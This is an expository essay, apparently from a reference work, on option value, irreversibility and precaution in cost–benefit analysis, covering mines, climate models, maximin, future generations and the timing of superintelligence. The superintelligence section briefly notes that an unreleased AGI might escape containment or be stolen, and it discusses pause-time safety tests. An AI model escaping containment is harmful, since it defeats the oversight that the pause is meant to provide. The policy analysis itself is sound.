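Traeger considers Dixit and Pindyck's value the more straightforward guide to a decision, but thinks quasi-option value better shows how much of the gain comes from learning. The terms are easy to mix up, even in official guidance. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its handbook on cost–benefit analysis, defines quasi-option value as the gain from waiting over the better of the two immediate commitments. For the mine that gives 2, which is Dixit and Pindyck's value, though the chapter calls it quasi-option value. Readers therefore need to know which subtraction produced an "option value" in a policy document to interpret it correctly.

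Neither quantity depends on risk aversion, the preference for a safe outcome over a gamble with the same average. Every figure for the mine and the widget factory is a plain average, so an authority or firm that did not mind risk would still wait, because the information lets it avoid a bad investment and still make a good one. People confuse option value with risk aversion partly because environmental economists had an older idea, also called option value, that does involve risk aversion. It is the difference between what people would pay in advance to be sure of having something, such as access to a park, and the average benefit they expect from it, and it can be negative. Arrow and Fisher called their own idea "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from the older one.

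### How much it adds in practice

The 7 that waiting is worth already includes the value of keeping the choice open, so adding quasi-option value to it would be double counting. The OECD chapter describes quasi-option value as a reminder to make decisions rationally and says it is not another component of what a forest or a lake is worth. The 1974 argument therefore supports giving irreversibility extra weight only if analysts have compared "now" with "never" without properly considering "later".

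How much this matters varies widely from case to case, and few researchers have tried to measure it. Fisher and Hanemann used the example of a wild relative of corn that botanists found in the remote mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, and that grows back every year without replanting. In *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, Fisher and Krutilla (1983) estimated that a successful hybrid could save American farmers about $4 billion a year in seed and ground preparation, though they called the number highly conjectural. Fisher and Hanemann assumed that preserving the land had a 25 per cent chance of bringing any future benefit and that developing it had a 90 per cent chance. The expected future benefits were $763 million from preservation and $3.1 billion from development.

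Despite that gap, they calculated a quasi-option value of $328 million, because in some cases the corn would prove more valuable than anything else on the land. On that estimate, the planner should develop the land now only if the immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than $328 million. A planner who ignored the chance of learning would develop it for any immediate advantage. They admit to "cheating", since they already knew that the plant existed, and they assumed the probabilities. The example still shows that an unlikely benefit can justify some delay even when development looks four times as valuable.

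The OECD chapter reports a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty about the forest's value justified conserving more of it. But this effect mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forest benefits the rest of the world and how quickly its value rises as forests become scarcer. If that finding is typical, a government that badly underprices its forests would gain more from correcting the price than from calculating an option value. There are too few studies to know whether it is.

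A survey about Clear Lake in Iowa, also described in the chapter, found a much larger effect, which favoured delaying environmental protection. Corrigan and colleagues asked people what they would pay to improve the lake's water quality, and how much less they would pay if they had to commit now instead of waiting a year to learn more. This discount was more than 75 per cent of what they would pay on average. The sample was only 158 people, and answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence of what people would actually pay. Even so, the survey usefully qualifies the redwood example, since money spent on a clean-up can also be hard to recover.

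### A precautionary principle for irreversible harm

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) applies this reasoning to regulation. Its Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle holds that when a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. Sunstein compares this to an investor who buys land containing gold that is too expensive to mine. The investor may never dig, but can do so if extraction costs fall. Any precaution that keeps later prevention possible can serve as the purchase, so regulators do not have to pay in cash. He calls the additional amount they should be willing to spend an "irreversibility premium" and writes that its proper size "depends on the details".

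Keeping options open sometimes requires action. The authorities could keep their options in the redwood forest by doing nothing, but doing nothing about emissions makes later control harder because greenhouse gases accumulate in the atmosphere. Sunstein discusses the American judge Richard Posner's view that modest emission cuts now would buy an option to slow or stop warming later at a lower cost. He notes that Posner is not using "option" in the technical sense, but thinks the argument comes close to it. Sunstein's "act, then learn" is therefore consistent with the 1974 models, though they seem at first to recommend waiting. In both cases, the regulator should prefer the course that will be cheaper to reverse, provided it does not cost too much in the meantime.

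Sunstein's principle is meant for regulators who do not know how likely a harm is, but every premium calculated so far has depended on a probability. A regulator who knew only that the mine had between a 10 and a 50 per cent chance of poisoning the water could not tell whether to wait, because opening the mine now is worth more at 10 per cent (15, against 9 for waiting) and waiting is worth more at 50 per cent (5, against a loss of 5 for opening now). Knowing that quasi-option value is never negative does not help, because the regulator needs to know whether it is large enough to change the decision.

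In some of these cases, the authority can decide from the reversal cost alone, without a probability. If closing the mine costs less than 10, the amount the authority earns in the first period, opening now is better than waiting even if harm is certain, because the authority still comes out ahead after paying for closure. This holds only if the geologists report in time and closure prevents all of the harm. When closure costs more than 10, the probability matters. At a cost of 20, waiting is better if harm is more likely than not, and at 40 or more, it is better if the chance of harm is above one in four. A regulator with a rough idea of the reversal cost can therefore approve projects that are cheap to reverse without estimating the probability of harm, and estimate it only for projects that are expensive to reverse.

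Sunstein qualifies the mine example by pointing out that irreversible losses can lie on both sides of a decision, and that regulation may cause some of them. A power company that replaces its equipment to cut emissions cannot get the money back if warming turns out to be milder than expected. A country that gives up fossil fuels may turn to nuclear energy, which also carries irreversible risks.

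## When waiting is irreversible too

In the mine example, the authority that waited gave up only $10 million. People who wait often lose more than that, sometimes permanently. If regulators spend another year testing a drug, the deaths of patients who needed it are as irreversible as deaths from an unsafe drug. The main objection to giving irreversibility extra weight is that precaution also causes irreversible losses, so the extra weight applies to both sides of a decision and may cancel out.

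### Precaution that forbids every course

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, directs this objection at the strong precautionary principle, which he defines as a rule requiring regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He accepts the weak version, which lets officials regulate without conclusive proof of harm, but argues that the strong version gives no guidance. Nearly every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some possible risk, so the rule forbids them all.

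One of Sunstein's examples is arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, the existing limit of 50 parts per billion might lead to more than 100 deaths a year. A proposed limit of 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. The strong principle seems to require the tighter limit, but expensive rules make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites estimates that regulation causes one death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million it costs. At those rates, $200 million a year would cause about 29, 13 or 4 deaths, so a limit that saved only six people might kill more than it saved. He does not endorse any of the three figures and says that researchers dispute the link itself. Officials also worried that higher water bills would drive some households to private wells, which contain a lot of arsenic.

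Other precautions replace one danger with another. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal, and builders who give up asbestos must use substitutes with risks of their own. Sunstein thinks the strong principle looks usable only because people notice some of these risks and miss the rest. They mind a loss more than a benefit they never received, so they easily overlook the patients a cautious drug regulator fails to save. They also tend to think of nature as benign, and they worry more about dangers that come easily to mind, such as air crashes, than about those that don't, such as heat waves.

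Defenders of precaution can reply that it corrects officials' tendency to neglect slow and distant harms. Sunstein finds this plausible in some settings. But he points out that environmental values sometimes support both sides, as with nuclear power, and that officials may also neglect the people whom regulation would hurt, such as poor families who would benefit from cheaper genetically modified food.

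A rule against all irreversible harm would be just as paralysing, because the drug regulator would break it by approving the drug and also by delaying it. Irreversibility cannot settle that choice, since the deaths on each side are equally permanent, so the regulator has to estimate how many people would die under each option. Giving irreversibility extra weight is milder than a ban, and it can still guide a choice when one course would be harder to correct than the other. Sunstein's objection means that officials who use such a weight must estimate how hard it would be to reverse both precaution and going ahead.

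When both courses destroy something for good, officials can also ask which loss has a substitute. *Reflections on Irreversibility* (Fisher, 2000) compares damming the Colorado River in the Grand Canyon with generating the same electricity from fossil fuel. The dam's opponents feared the permanent loss of two billion years of natural history recorded in the canyon walls. Burning the fuel is irreversible too, but other deposits or energy sources can replace it. People value the canyon itself and may accept no substitute. Fisher therefore considers the canyon the more significant loss, though he adds that an irreversible decision can still be the right one.

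### Lasting emissions and sunk investment

Economists have built models of climate policy with an irreversible loss on each side. Carbon dioxide stays in the air, and money spent on equipment for cutting emissions cannot be recovered. Kolstad (1996) analysed the two together in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*. A planner who expects to learn more about warming may want to emit less now, in case warming is dangerous, or to invest less in the equipment now, in case warming is mild. According to Fisher, which motive is stronger in Kolstad's model depends on how quickly the gas decays, how quickly the equipment wears out, and how much damage the planner expects.

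Kolstad also simulated the problem over many periods with a version of DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy. Sunk capital had a significant effect on the best policy, but lasting emissions did not. Emissions counted as irreversible in the simulation because they could not fall below zero, a limit that matters only if the planner would want negative emissions. If a country emits 60 units in one decade and then learns that its total over two decades should be 80 instead of the planned 120, it can still reach 80 by emitting 20 in the second decade. It would be unable to correct its mistake only if the right total turned out to be below 60. Kolstad's planner never wanted negative emissions, so a little more abatement later could always make up for too little earlier.

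That finding depends on damage building up gradually. Fisher notes that most economic models of the time left out essentially irreversible catastrophes, such as the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet. If a country's early emissions had already set off such a change, deeper cuts later would not undo it.

Even with no sunk capital, the prospect of learning more later can be a reason to cut emissions less now. Suppose a country will emit 6 units in each of two periods unless it makes cuts. Cutting *a* units in one period costs *a*²/2, so doubling a cut quadruples its cost. Warming is equally likely to be harmless or harmful. If it is harmful, the damage equals the square of total emissions over both periods, after cuts.

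| | Cut now | Cut later | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner will learn nothing | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| The planner will learn the truth before the second period | 3 | 0 if harmless, 6 if harmful | 18 |

The planner who expects an answer cuts 3 units now instead of 4, because the cuts may prove unnecessary and there is still time for a large cut later if one is needed. This is the opposite of the irreversibility effect in the redwood example. The forest's owners had to choose between logging and not logging, whereas a country can choose any level of emissions and adjust it later. The planner still makes a substantial cut now, so the result doesn't justify doing nothing.

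The economist Larry Epstein worked out in 1980 when learning should reduce an early commitment and when it should increase it. Let *x* be emissions now, π the probability that the planner will later give to harmful warming, and *J*(*x*, π) the best payoff the planner can then expect. Epstein's test uses the slope of *J* with respect to *x*, which is the change in that payoff from one more unit of emissions today. Research spreads out the planner's later beliefs. Someone who now thinks harm is 50 per cent likely will come to think it certain or impossible. If the slope is concave in π (its graph bends downwards), its average over those two extremes is lower than its value at 50 per cent, so extra emissions today look worse on average and a planner who expects to learn should emit less. If the slope is convex (its graph bends upwards), the planner should emit at least as much as without learning.

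The example in the table meets the convex condition, but it would meet neither condition if harmful warming could be so severe that the planner wanted negative emissions in the second period. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) show that even the simplest model of global warming fails both of Epstein's conditions, so economists cannot use his theorem to argue that the prospect of better climate science justifies deeper cuts now. They found another condition that would justify deeper cuts. As Fisher explains it, the prospect of learning lowers early emissions if the ban on negative emissions in the second period would already constrain a planner who expected to learn nothing.

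In a working-paper version, Ulph and Ulph also put numbers into an existing empirical model of warming. For most of the values they tried, a planner who expected better information about damage should cut emissions less now than one who did not. Anyone who cites the 1974 papers as proof that climate uncertainty calls for earlier action has to explain why this result is wrong or does not apply.

### Attitudes to risk

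Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* that the answer can also depend on how people feel about risk. In their model, people consume a substance that may turn out to be toxic over two periods, and the harm depends on how much has accumulated. Scientists report on the danger after the first period. The coming report is a reason to postpone sacrifices, since people will soon know whether they are necessary. But it also makes people's future consumption more variable, because they plan to consume a lot if the news is good and little if it is bad. *Prudence*, in the economist's sense, is the tendency to save more when future income becomes riskier, and here it leads people to consume less now.

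Gollier and colleagues show that the prospect of a report brings prevention forward only if prudence is more than twice as large as risk aversion. If *v* is the utility people get from consumption in the second period, the condition is

−*v*‴/*v*″ > 2 × (−*v*″/*v*′)

where each prime marks one more round of differentiation. For a standard family of utility functions, in which people feel the same about a gamble over a given percentage of their consumption however rich they are, the condition holds only when a measure called relative risk aversion is below 1. Someone at exactly 1 would be indifferent to a fair coin toss that either doubled or halved their consumption. People below 1 would accept the toss, and they are the ones who should cut back early when research is on the way. People above 1 would refuse it, and they should cut back less than if no research were coming. Precaution of this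 kind therefore suits people who are fairly tolerant of risk, which is not what most advocates of precaution would expect.

Gollier and colleagues call their conditions "quite restrictive but plausible". They also found that the analysis is basically the same whether or not people can undo past consumption. In their model, then, the results depend mainly on accumulation and attitudes to risk, and irreversibility adds little.

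Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than this literature suggests. They argue that the condition on prudence is sufficient but not necessary for the effect, and that the real exceptions are special cases that probably matter little in practice. The two positions are closer than they look, because Gollier and colleagues asked what would guarantee earlier prevention for every possible improvement in information, and failing that test does not rule out earlier prevention for a particular improvement. But the reply does not refute the Ulphs' simulations, in which learning lowered abatement. A regulator who wants to rely on the irreversibility effect for a problem that builds up gradually has to model that problem, because no general theorem covers it.

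### Which irreversibility is stronger?

Fisher and Narain (2003), in *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility*, compared the size of the opposing effects. They assumed that the chance of serious damage rises with the amount of greenhouse gas in the air, so that abatement makes a disaster less likely. Economists call this endogenous risk, and Kolstad and the Ulphs had left it out. In Fisher and Narain's two-period model, endogenous risk and the persistence of the gases both increase the best level of early investment in abatement, while sunk capital reduces it and has the largest effect of the three. The charts in their 2002 draft suggest how large the gap is. The scale for early investment runs from zero to $35 billion when they vary how easily owners can convert their equipment to other uses, but only from $18.6 billion to $20 billion when they vary how fast the gases decay.

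*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming* (Narain and Fisher, 1998) had found the opposite, that lasting gases mattered more than sunk capital, but it used a different model. That model covered many periods and included a catastrophe that reduced human welfare to zero for ever. It also compared gases that people could remove from the air with gases that they could not, a much greater difference than that between fast and slow decay. By 2000 they had changed to the two-period model, and Fisher still said, "loosely speaking", that lasting gases tended to matter more, but he was summarising propositions about the direction of each effect. The published ranking comes from putting numbers into the model, so it is better evidence about the size of the effects. Even so, a ranking that reversed between two models by the same economists is not a secure basis for policy, and Fisher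 warned that conclusions in this area can be quite sensitive to how economists model reality.

The two-period model also leaves out sunk capital on the polluting side. Suppose electricity from a new coal plant costs $55 per megawatt-hour, $25 for construction and $30 for operation, and clean electricity costs $50. An investor who has built nothing yet should choose the clean source. Once the coal plant exists, its owner cannot recover the construction cost and can undercut the clean source by selling at any price between $30 and $50. A carbon charge would then have to exceed $20 per megawatt-hour to make clean electricity cheaper, although none was necessary before construction. A government that waits for better climate science while investors keep building such plants makes the eventual emissions cuts more expensive.

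Baldwin, Cai and Kuralbayeva (2019), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied this kind of investment with a detailed model of the climate and the economy. A policy to reduce emissions also discourages investors from building polluting plants, which makes the short-term reductions larger. The paper calls this the "irreversibility effect", but it is different from Henry's effect, which comes from learning. A summary from the Centre for Climate Change Economics and Policy, also titled *To build or not to build?*, reports that in a simplified version of the model, investors had to stop building dirty plants in 2020 to avoid stranding capital, that is, leaving plants unused before they wear out.

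Sunk cost is therefore a weaker argument for delay than Fisher and Narain's ranking suggests. Money can be sunk in coal plants that have to close early as well as in wind farms that turn out to be unnecessary. Where old power stations need replacing anyway, someone will sink the money either way, and the planner can only influence what it buys. The argument is stronger where the choice is between new equipment and none, as when a government considers paying for carbon capture on a plant that would otherwise run unchanged.

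### When only building teaches

So far, the planner has learned by waiting, but sometimes people can learn only by going ahead. Suppose a survey in the mine example cannot show whether the mine will poison the water, but one period of operation would. If the other figures stay the same and the mine still cannot close once it is open, opening it now is still worth 5. Waiting is worth 0 instead of 7, because the authority learns nothing by waiting.

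The authority might do better with a pilot. Suppose it opens a tenth of the mine, which earns a tenth as much and would do a tenth of the harm, and expands only if the water stays clean. The pilot earns 1 in the first period. If the mine is harmless, which has a probability of 0.7, the authority earns the full 10 in the second period, adding 7 to the expected value. If it is harmful, which has a probability of 0.3, the pilot earns another 1 but does harm of 5. That net loss of 4 reduces the expected value by 1.2. The total is 1 + 7 − 1.2 = 6.8, almost as much as the 7 that waiting was worth when geologists could learn from a survey.

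This result depends on the pilot being informative. If the small mine revealed nothing, the authority would do best not to expand, since opening the rest of the mine without that information has a negative expected value. The pilot would therefore be better than opening the whole mine only if it had at least about a 71 per cent chance of giving a clear answer. A tenth of a mine might be too small to affect the water measurably, just as a drug trial with a hundred patients will probably miss a side effect that occurs in one person in ten thousand.

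The harm from a small trial must also stay small. If the pilot could do harm of more than 11, about a fifth of the full amount, opening the whole mine at once would be better. If it could do the full 50, the pilot would be worth −6.7, which is worse than never opening the mine. This could happen with an organism that spreads by itself, because releasing ten may eventually do as much damage as releasing ten thousand. Before approving a trial of such a technology, officials need evidence from outside the trial that they can contain it.

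People can sometimes learn by restricting a technology, too. A city that closes half its streets to cars for a month learns about traffic and air quality, and it can reopen the streets the next day. When people could learn the same thing by restricting a technology or expanding it, the option that is easier to undo is usually the better experiment.

### The cost of delaying superintelligence

The most ambitious version of the argument against waiting concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written for years about the danger that it might wipe out humanity, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) treats delay as deadly too. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence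 to cure disease and ageing if it goes well.

Bostrom adopts a *person-affecting* standpoint, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a risk *x* of killing everyone at once, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40. Any risk below about 97 per cent passes. His general condition is

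*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly chances of death before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after.

The 97 per cent figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good. The figure also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom considers a discount rate of 3 per cent later in the paper. Applying that rate to the simple choice between launching now and never launching reduces the highest acceptable risk to about 44 per cent if quality of life stays the same.

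One objection is that the same calculation would approve killing 97 per cent of people to benefit the other 3 per cent. If the survivors got 1,400 years each, the average would be 42 years per person, which is more than 40. Hardly anyone would accept that policy, even if a fair lottery chose the survivors. Bostrom's case differs because everyone would share the same fate, so nobody would die for another person's benefit. But the objection shows that a higher average is not enough to justify imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it. Bostrom allows for reluctance to gamble by giving extra years less value the longer a life already is. But with the setting he takes from health economics and no discounting, the acceptable risk falls only to about 93 per cent.

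Bostrom does not recommend launching at a risk of 97 per cent if people could soon lower it. Most of his paper is about how long to wait, and he finds that the best delay is usually short, often a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research makes slow progress. The best delay is longest when progress is neither so fast that a long wait is unnecessary nor so slow that it is pointless.

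If people have a remaining life expectancy of 40 years and a constant death rate, 2.5 per cent of them die each year. If the risk at launch is 20 per cent, four-fifths of those who die during a year's delay would have lived very long lives had the launch not been delayed. Without discounting, another year's delay is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about 1.9 percentage points.

That figure is too high because the model's constant death rate does not match Bostrom's own count of 170,000 deaths a day. That count comes to about 62 million deaths a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. The average person has decades left, but most deaths come late in life, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies. At the actual rate, another year of delay would be justified if it reduced the risk by about half a percentage point. The case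 for delay is therefore considerably stronger than Bostrom's figures suggest, even for someone who accepts his standpoint and his 1,400 years.

Bostrom's practical proposal is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and then to pause briefly before deploying it fully. This plan has the same structure as the mine's pilot. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, they can examine it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom therefore expects safety work to progress very rapidly for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and much more slowly after that. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. In some, reaching AGI sooner is worthwhile because this stage then starts earlier.

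Bostrom also models a pause with safety tests, in which developers initially don't know which of seven possible values, from 1 to 99 per cent, the risk takes. The chance of failing a test equals the system's current risk, so a system with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe would pass four times in five. Such tests identify terrible systems but can barely distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. They still improve the expected result, because developers can launch early after repeated passes and keep working after failures. Bostrom adds that the tests' value depends on whether the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results, and warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

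Bostrom's advice to hurry to AGI and then pause works only if the unreleased system can be contained. If it could escape, or if a rival could steal and launch it, then building it would already carry much of the risk that the pause is supposed to reduce. Moving faster would also leave less time to prepare that containment. The plan therefore depends on developers' ability to stop at the right moment, and Bostrom notes that intense competition currently drives their investment.

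The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, argued in July 2026 for a much longer delay, until 2040. If superintelligence were available now, about 870 million people, just over a tenth of the population, would die during a fourteen-year wait at today's death rate. From Bostrom's standpoint, the delay could be worthwhile only if the risk of launching now were above about 10 per cent. If the present risk were 20 per cent, the delay would have to reduce it to about 12 per cent or less. At his constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, nearly 30 per cent of people would die before 2040, and no improvement in safety could justify waiting unless the present risk were above about 29 per cent.

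People who also care about future generations should accept a longer delay, because extinction would prevent all of those generations from existing, whereas the deaths during a delay would not. Bostrom leaves this standpoint for later work, but says he showed in 2003 that it can in theory justify even very long delays if they make extinction less likely. A delay is also easier to correct than a launch. Governments that agreed to wait until 2040 could change their minds in 2032 if the tests were going well or the wait was doing too much harm. They could not bring back those who had died by then, but there would still be people alive to change the policy, unlike after a fatal launch.

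## Arguments that do not depend on learning more later

Suppose the geologists in the mine example have finished their work and nobody expects to learn more about the water. The quasi-option value of waiting is then zero, and the authority has to choose between opening the mine and leaving it closed for good. An economist using the 1974 models would count the full cost of a poisoned aquifer but add nothing for its permanence. Philosophers and lawyers have offered other reasons for treating permanent losses differently, which would apply even if nobody ever learned more.

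### Losses that nothing can make good

In *Irreplaceable Value*, Bradford (2024) imagines that a demon destroys the Sistine Chapel. The best living architects and artists then build a new chapel with even more impressive paintings. If only the total amount of value mattered, nobody would have reason to mourn the old chapel. People would even have had a reason to knock it down themselves if that was the way to get the better one. Bradford finds this conclusion appalling, and few people would accept it.

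The argument assumes that some things have a value no substitute can restore, and that compensation works by replacing what someone has lost with something of equal value. If so, compensation for losing these things always falls short, and people have a reason to protect them that does not apply to things whose loss could be made good. This reason holds even if everyone already knows exactly how valuable the things are.

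For Bradford, a thing has irreplaceable value when its value comes from features that nothing new can have. Nobody can make another ceiling painted by Michelangelo, even if a new ceiling could be beautiful too. Almost every object has some such feature, since even an ordinary coin has scratches with a unique history. Bradford therefore adds that the feature must be central to the object's value. The grime built up on a wooden chair over two centuries is part of its patina, and fresh grime would make the patina a fake. The dust in a cloud at sunset also has a unique history, but different dust would leave the sunset just as beautiful.

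Ordinary policy analysis struggles to account for value that comes from an object's past. Martin (1979), in *The Concept of the Irreplaceable*, argues that utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much well-being they produce, can explain most appeals to irreplaceability but cannot justify preserving something because of its history. The problem is worse when the people who bear the loss are not yet born. Chichilnisky, Beltratti and Heal, in *Uncertain future preferences and conservation*, see no clear way to compensate later generations for the destruction of a unique asset such as Amazonia.

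A critic can object that if irreplaceable value always came first, someone ought to live on thin gruel for life to save a mediocre painting, a case that Bradford discusses. If it doesn't always come first, somebody has to decide how much to give up for it, and the loss gets a price like any other. Sunstein, who denies that such things are infinitely valuable, accepts this and adds that people who refuse to equate a species with money still put an implicit price on it. They can't work out what that price should be from the idea that the loss differs in kind from a loss of money, which philosophers call *incommensurability*. Precautions can also destroy irreplaceable things. Westeren (2025), in *Preserving value in the face of climate change*, points out that ending the use of coal can quickly unravel a mining community's way of life.

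Bradford replies that the reasons for preserving something can be stronger than its value alone would suggest without being unlimited. Suppose a council can afford one flood barrier, and surveys value a warehouse and a neolithic village at $20 million each. Price alone gives the council no reason to prefer either, but on Bradford's account it should protect the village, probably even if the warehouse were worth a little more. Bradford leaves open how much more. The council should also check that the surveyed price does not already reflect the village's irreplaceability, to avoid counting it twice.

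This reply seems sound, but it does not cover irreversible losses that have a good substitute, and some losses are hard to classify. The poet Gerard Manley Hopkins mourned a row of poplars felled beside the Thames near Oxford, and people have since replanted them twice. Westeren notes that nobody can now ask Hopkins whether the new trees would have made up for the old ones. Westeren thinks most of the irreplaceable value that matters for climate policy comes from relationships communities have built with places, objects and practices. If so, officials cannot identify it without asking those communities.

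### Preparing for the worst case

*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner in which a person must choose between two options. The first leads either to a gain of $100 or to being shot, and the second leads either to a gain of $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Nobody knows how likely each result is. Most people would choose the second option because its worst case is far less bad, and maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, recommends the same. The argument for applying maximin to new technologies is that officials often cannot estimate probabilities either, and that without probabilities it is sensible to avoid the worst outcome. If that outcome is a permanent catastrophe, the argument implies that they should avoid the option that could lead to it.

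Maximin is extremely conservative when used as a general rule. In the now-or-never version of the mine example, an official who follows it would leave the mine closed to avoid a possible loss of $30 million, even if a harmless mine would earn $20 billion. Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) gives the example of a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cost $10 million, which the rule would require regulators to ban. A society that followed maximin everywhere could spend its whole budget on the first few catastrophes of unknown probability and have nothing left for a very bad hazard with a 90 per cent chance of occurring. Sunstein calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to make people worse off.

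Economists have also objected that only someone with an infinite dislike of risk would follow maximin. Sunstein rejects this objection because it assumes that people can assign probabilities. But he thinks complete uncertainty is rare in regulation. Officials can often give at least a range, such as a 0.02 to 0.05 per cent chance of disaster, and in those cases the objection applies.

In *Ethics and climate change*, Gardiner (2010) defends a narrower rule, using three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that precaution would secure, and face unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner also requires the threat to be credible, which prevents people from using the rule to stop anything they can imagine going wrong.

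The second condition is the most contentious. Sunstein argues that it makes the rule trivial, since everyone would agree to avoid a catastrophe at almost no cost, and that real precautions against climate change are expensive. Gardiner answers that a large sum of money can still matter little. If a country could avoid catastrophic warming and guarantee everyone a decent life by getting its luxury goods two years later, the delay might be unimportant even if it were expensive. This is a good answer for luxuries, but it does not help where precaution would raise the price of energy for poor households, or where people expect a technology to save lives. Anyone who shares Bostrom's hope that superintelligence will cure ageing cares a great deal about the possible gains from AI, so the condition fails for them.

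Sunstein's own conditions are looser. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule would not itself cause very large losses. Officials can often judge these roughly without any probabilities. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) had already given two other reasons for precautions against worst cases. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. Both reasons would apply even if officials knew the probabilities.

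Worst-case arguments have a mixed record. Earlier writers applied them to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and Sunstein now considers both examples badly out of date. He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable in some cases, including AI, if people face a catastrophe of unknown probability and cannot prudently wait to learn more.

An official who follows maximin compares how bad the worst cases are, and irreversibility counts only if it makes one of them worse. Irreversibility matters separately when people take the same risk many times. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2 per cent. Häggström warns against applying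 such a figure to each new AI model separately, because the risks accumulate. If the risks are independent, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases at 2 per cent each is slightly less than half.

If each of 35 releases carried a 2 per cent chance of a power cut, they would cause fewer than one power cut on average, and engineers could restore the supply. Extinction would be permanent, which is a reason to limit the total risk across all the releases, even if nobody learns anything between them. To keep that total to 2 per cent, each release could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

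### The authority of people not yet born

When a generation makes an irreversible choice, later people must live with it despite having had no say. Westeren argues that future people are entitled to form their own ideas of a good life and to have the options they need to pursue them. They cannot exercise these rights yet, so people alive today hold the rights in trust, much as parents do for a young child. A trustee is supposed to preserve someone's rights without exercising them on that person's behalf. Westeren concludes that people today should prioritize postponing irreversible commitments.

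Some philosophers doubt that future people can have such rights, because of what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. A major policy changes who has children together and when, and therefore who is born. Someone living on a ruined coast in 2150 would never have existed under a better policy, so they cannot complain that the policy made them worse off. Westeren avoids the problem by attaching the rights to a position that somebody will occupy. Whoever lives on that coast can say that earlier people knew someone would be there and failed to act as they should have.

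A stronger objection is that every choice, including the choice to be cautious, shapes what later people inherit. Häggström notes that if everyone affected by a large engineering project had a veto, hardly any such project could go ahead. Future people cannot even be asked, so requiring their consent would rule out every lasting decision. Sunstein also reports the argument that expensive precautions can leave later generations with fewer resources to deal with whatever damage occurs. Suppose a government can either spend $1 billion on saving a wetland or invest it for a century at 3 per cent. Its successors will inherit either the wetland or about $19 billion, and it is hard to argue that leaving them the money denies them a say.

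Westeren concedes that influence is unavoidable but thinks its extent matters. People today can leave a varied range of options, avoid trying to determine what their successors will value, and pass on democratic institutions through which later people can reverse earlier decisions. On this view, the government in the example should compare what its successors could do with each inheritance. They could spend $19 billion on almost anything except that wetland, but if they inherited the wetland and drained and sold it, they would probably get much less. The argument therefore favours the wetland only if nothing similar will be available to buy. It also matters whether the government would really invest the money, because otherwise later people might get neither.

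Under Westeren's Trusteeship Principle, people should make the worst-off generation as autonomous as possible, unless the present generation would have to give up too much of its autonomy to do so. The present generation decides what is too much, though it is supposed to decide as a trustee. This is a weak safeguard, since the people deciding are the ones who would lose autonomy. But some limit on sacrifice is necessary, because there may be so many future generations that their claims would otherwise leave the present one with no freedom.

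The principle is most convincing for choices that would take away nearly all of later people's control over their lives. Westeren borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a man trapped in a pit has enough food but can decide only whether to eat or sleep now or a little later, and similar matters. Westeren thinks it would be a much more serious wrong to condemn future people to lives like this man's than to reduce the number of options they have.

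### Values that may be mistaken or may change

Confident people have often been wrong about morality, and nobody can be sure which of today's moral views are mistaken. People can correct an arrangement that rests on a mistaken view only if they can still change it, so arrangements that can be changed are better, other things being equal. This argument resembles the one for option value, with moral views in place of scientific findings. But it does not require anyone to expect a discovery, since later people may disagree with their ancestors without having learned anything new.

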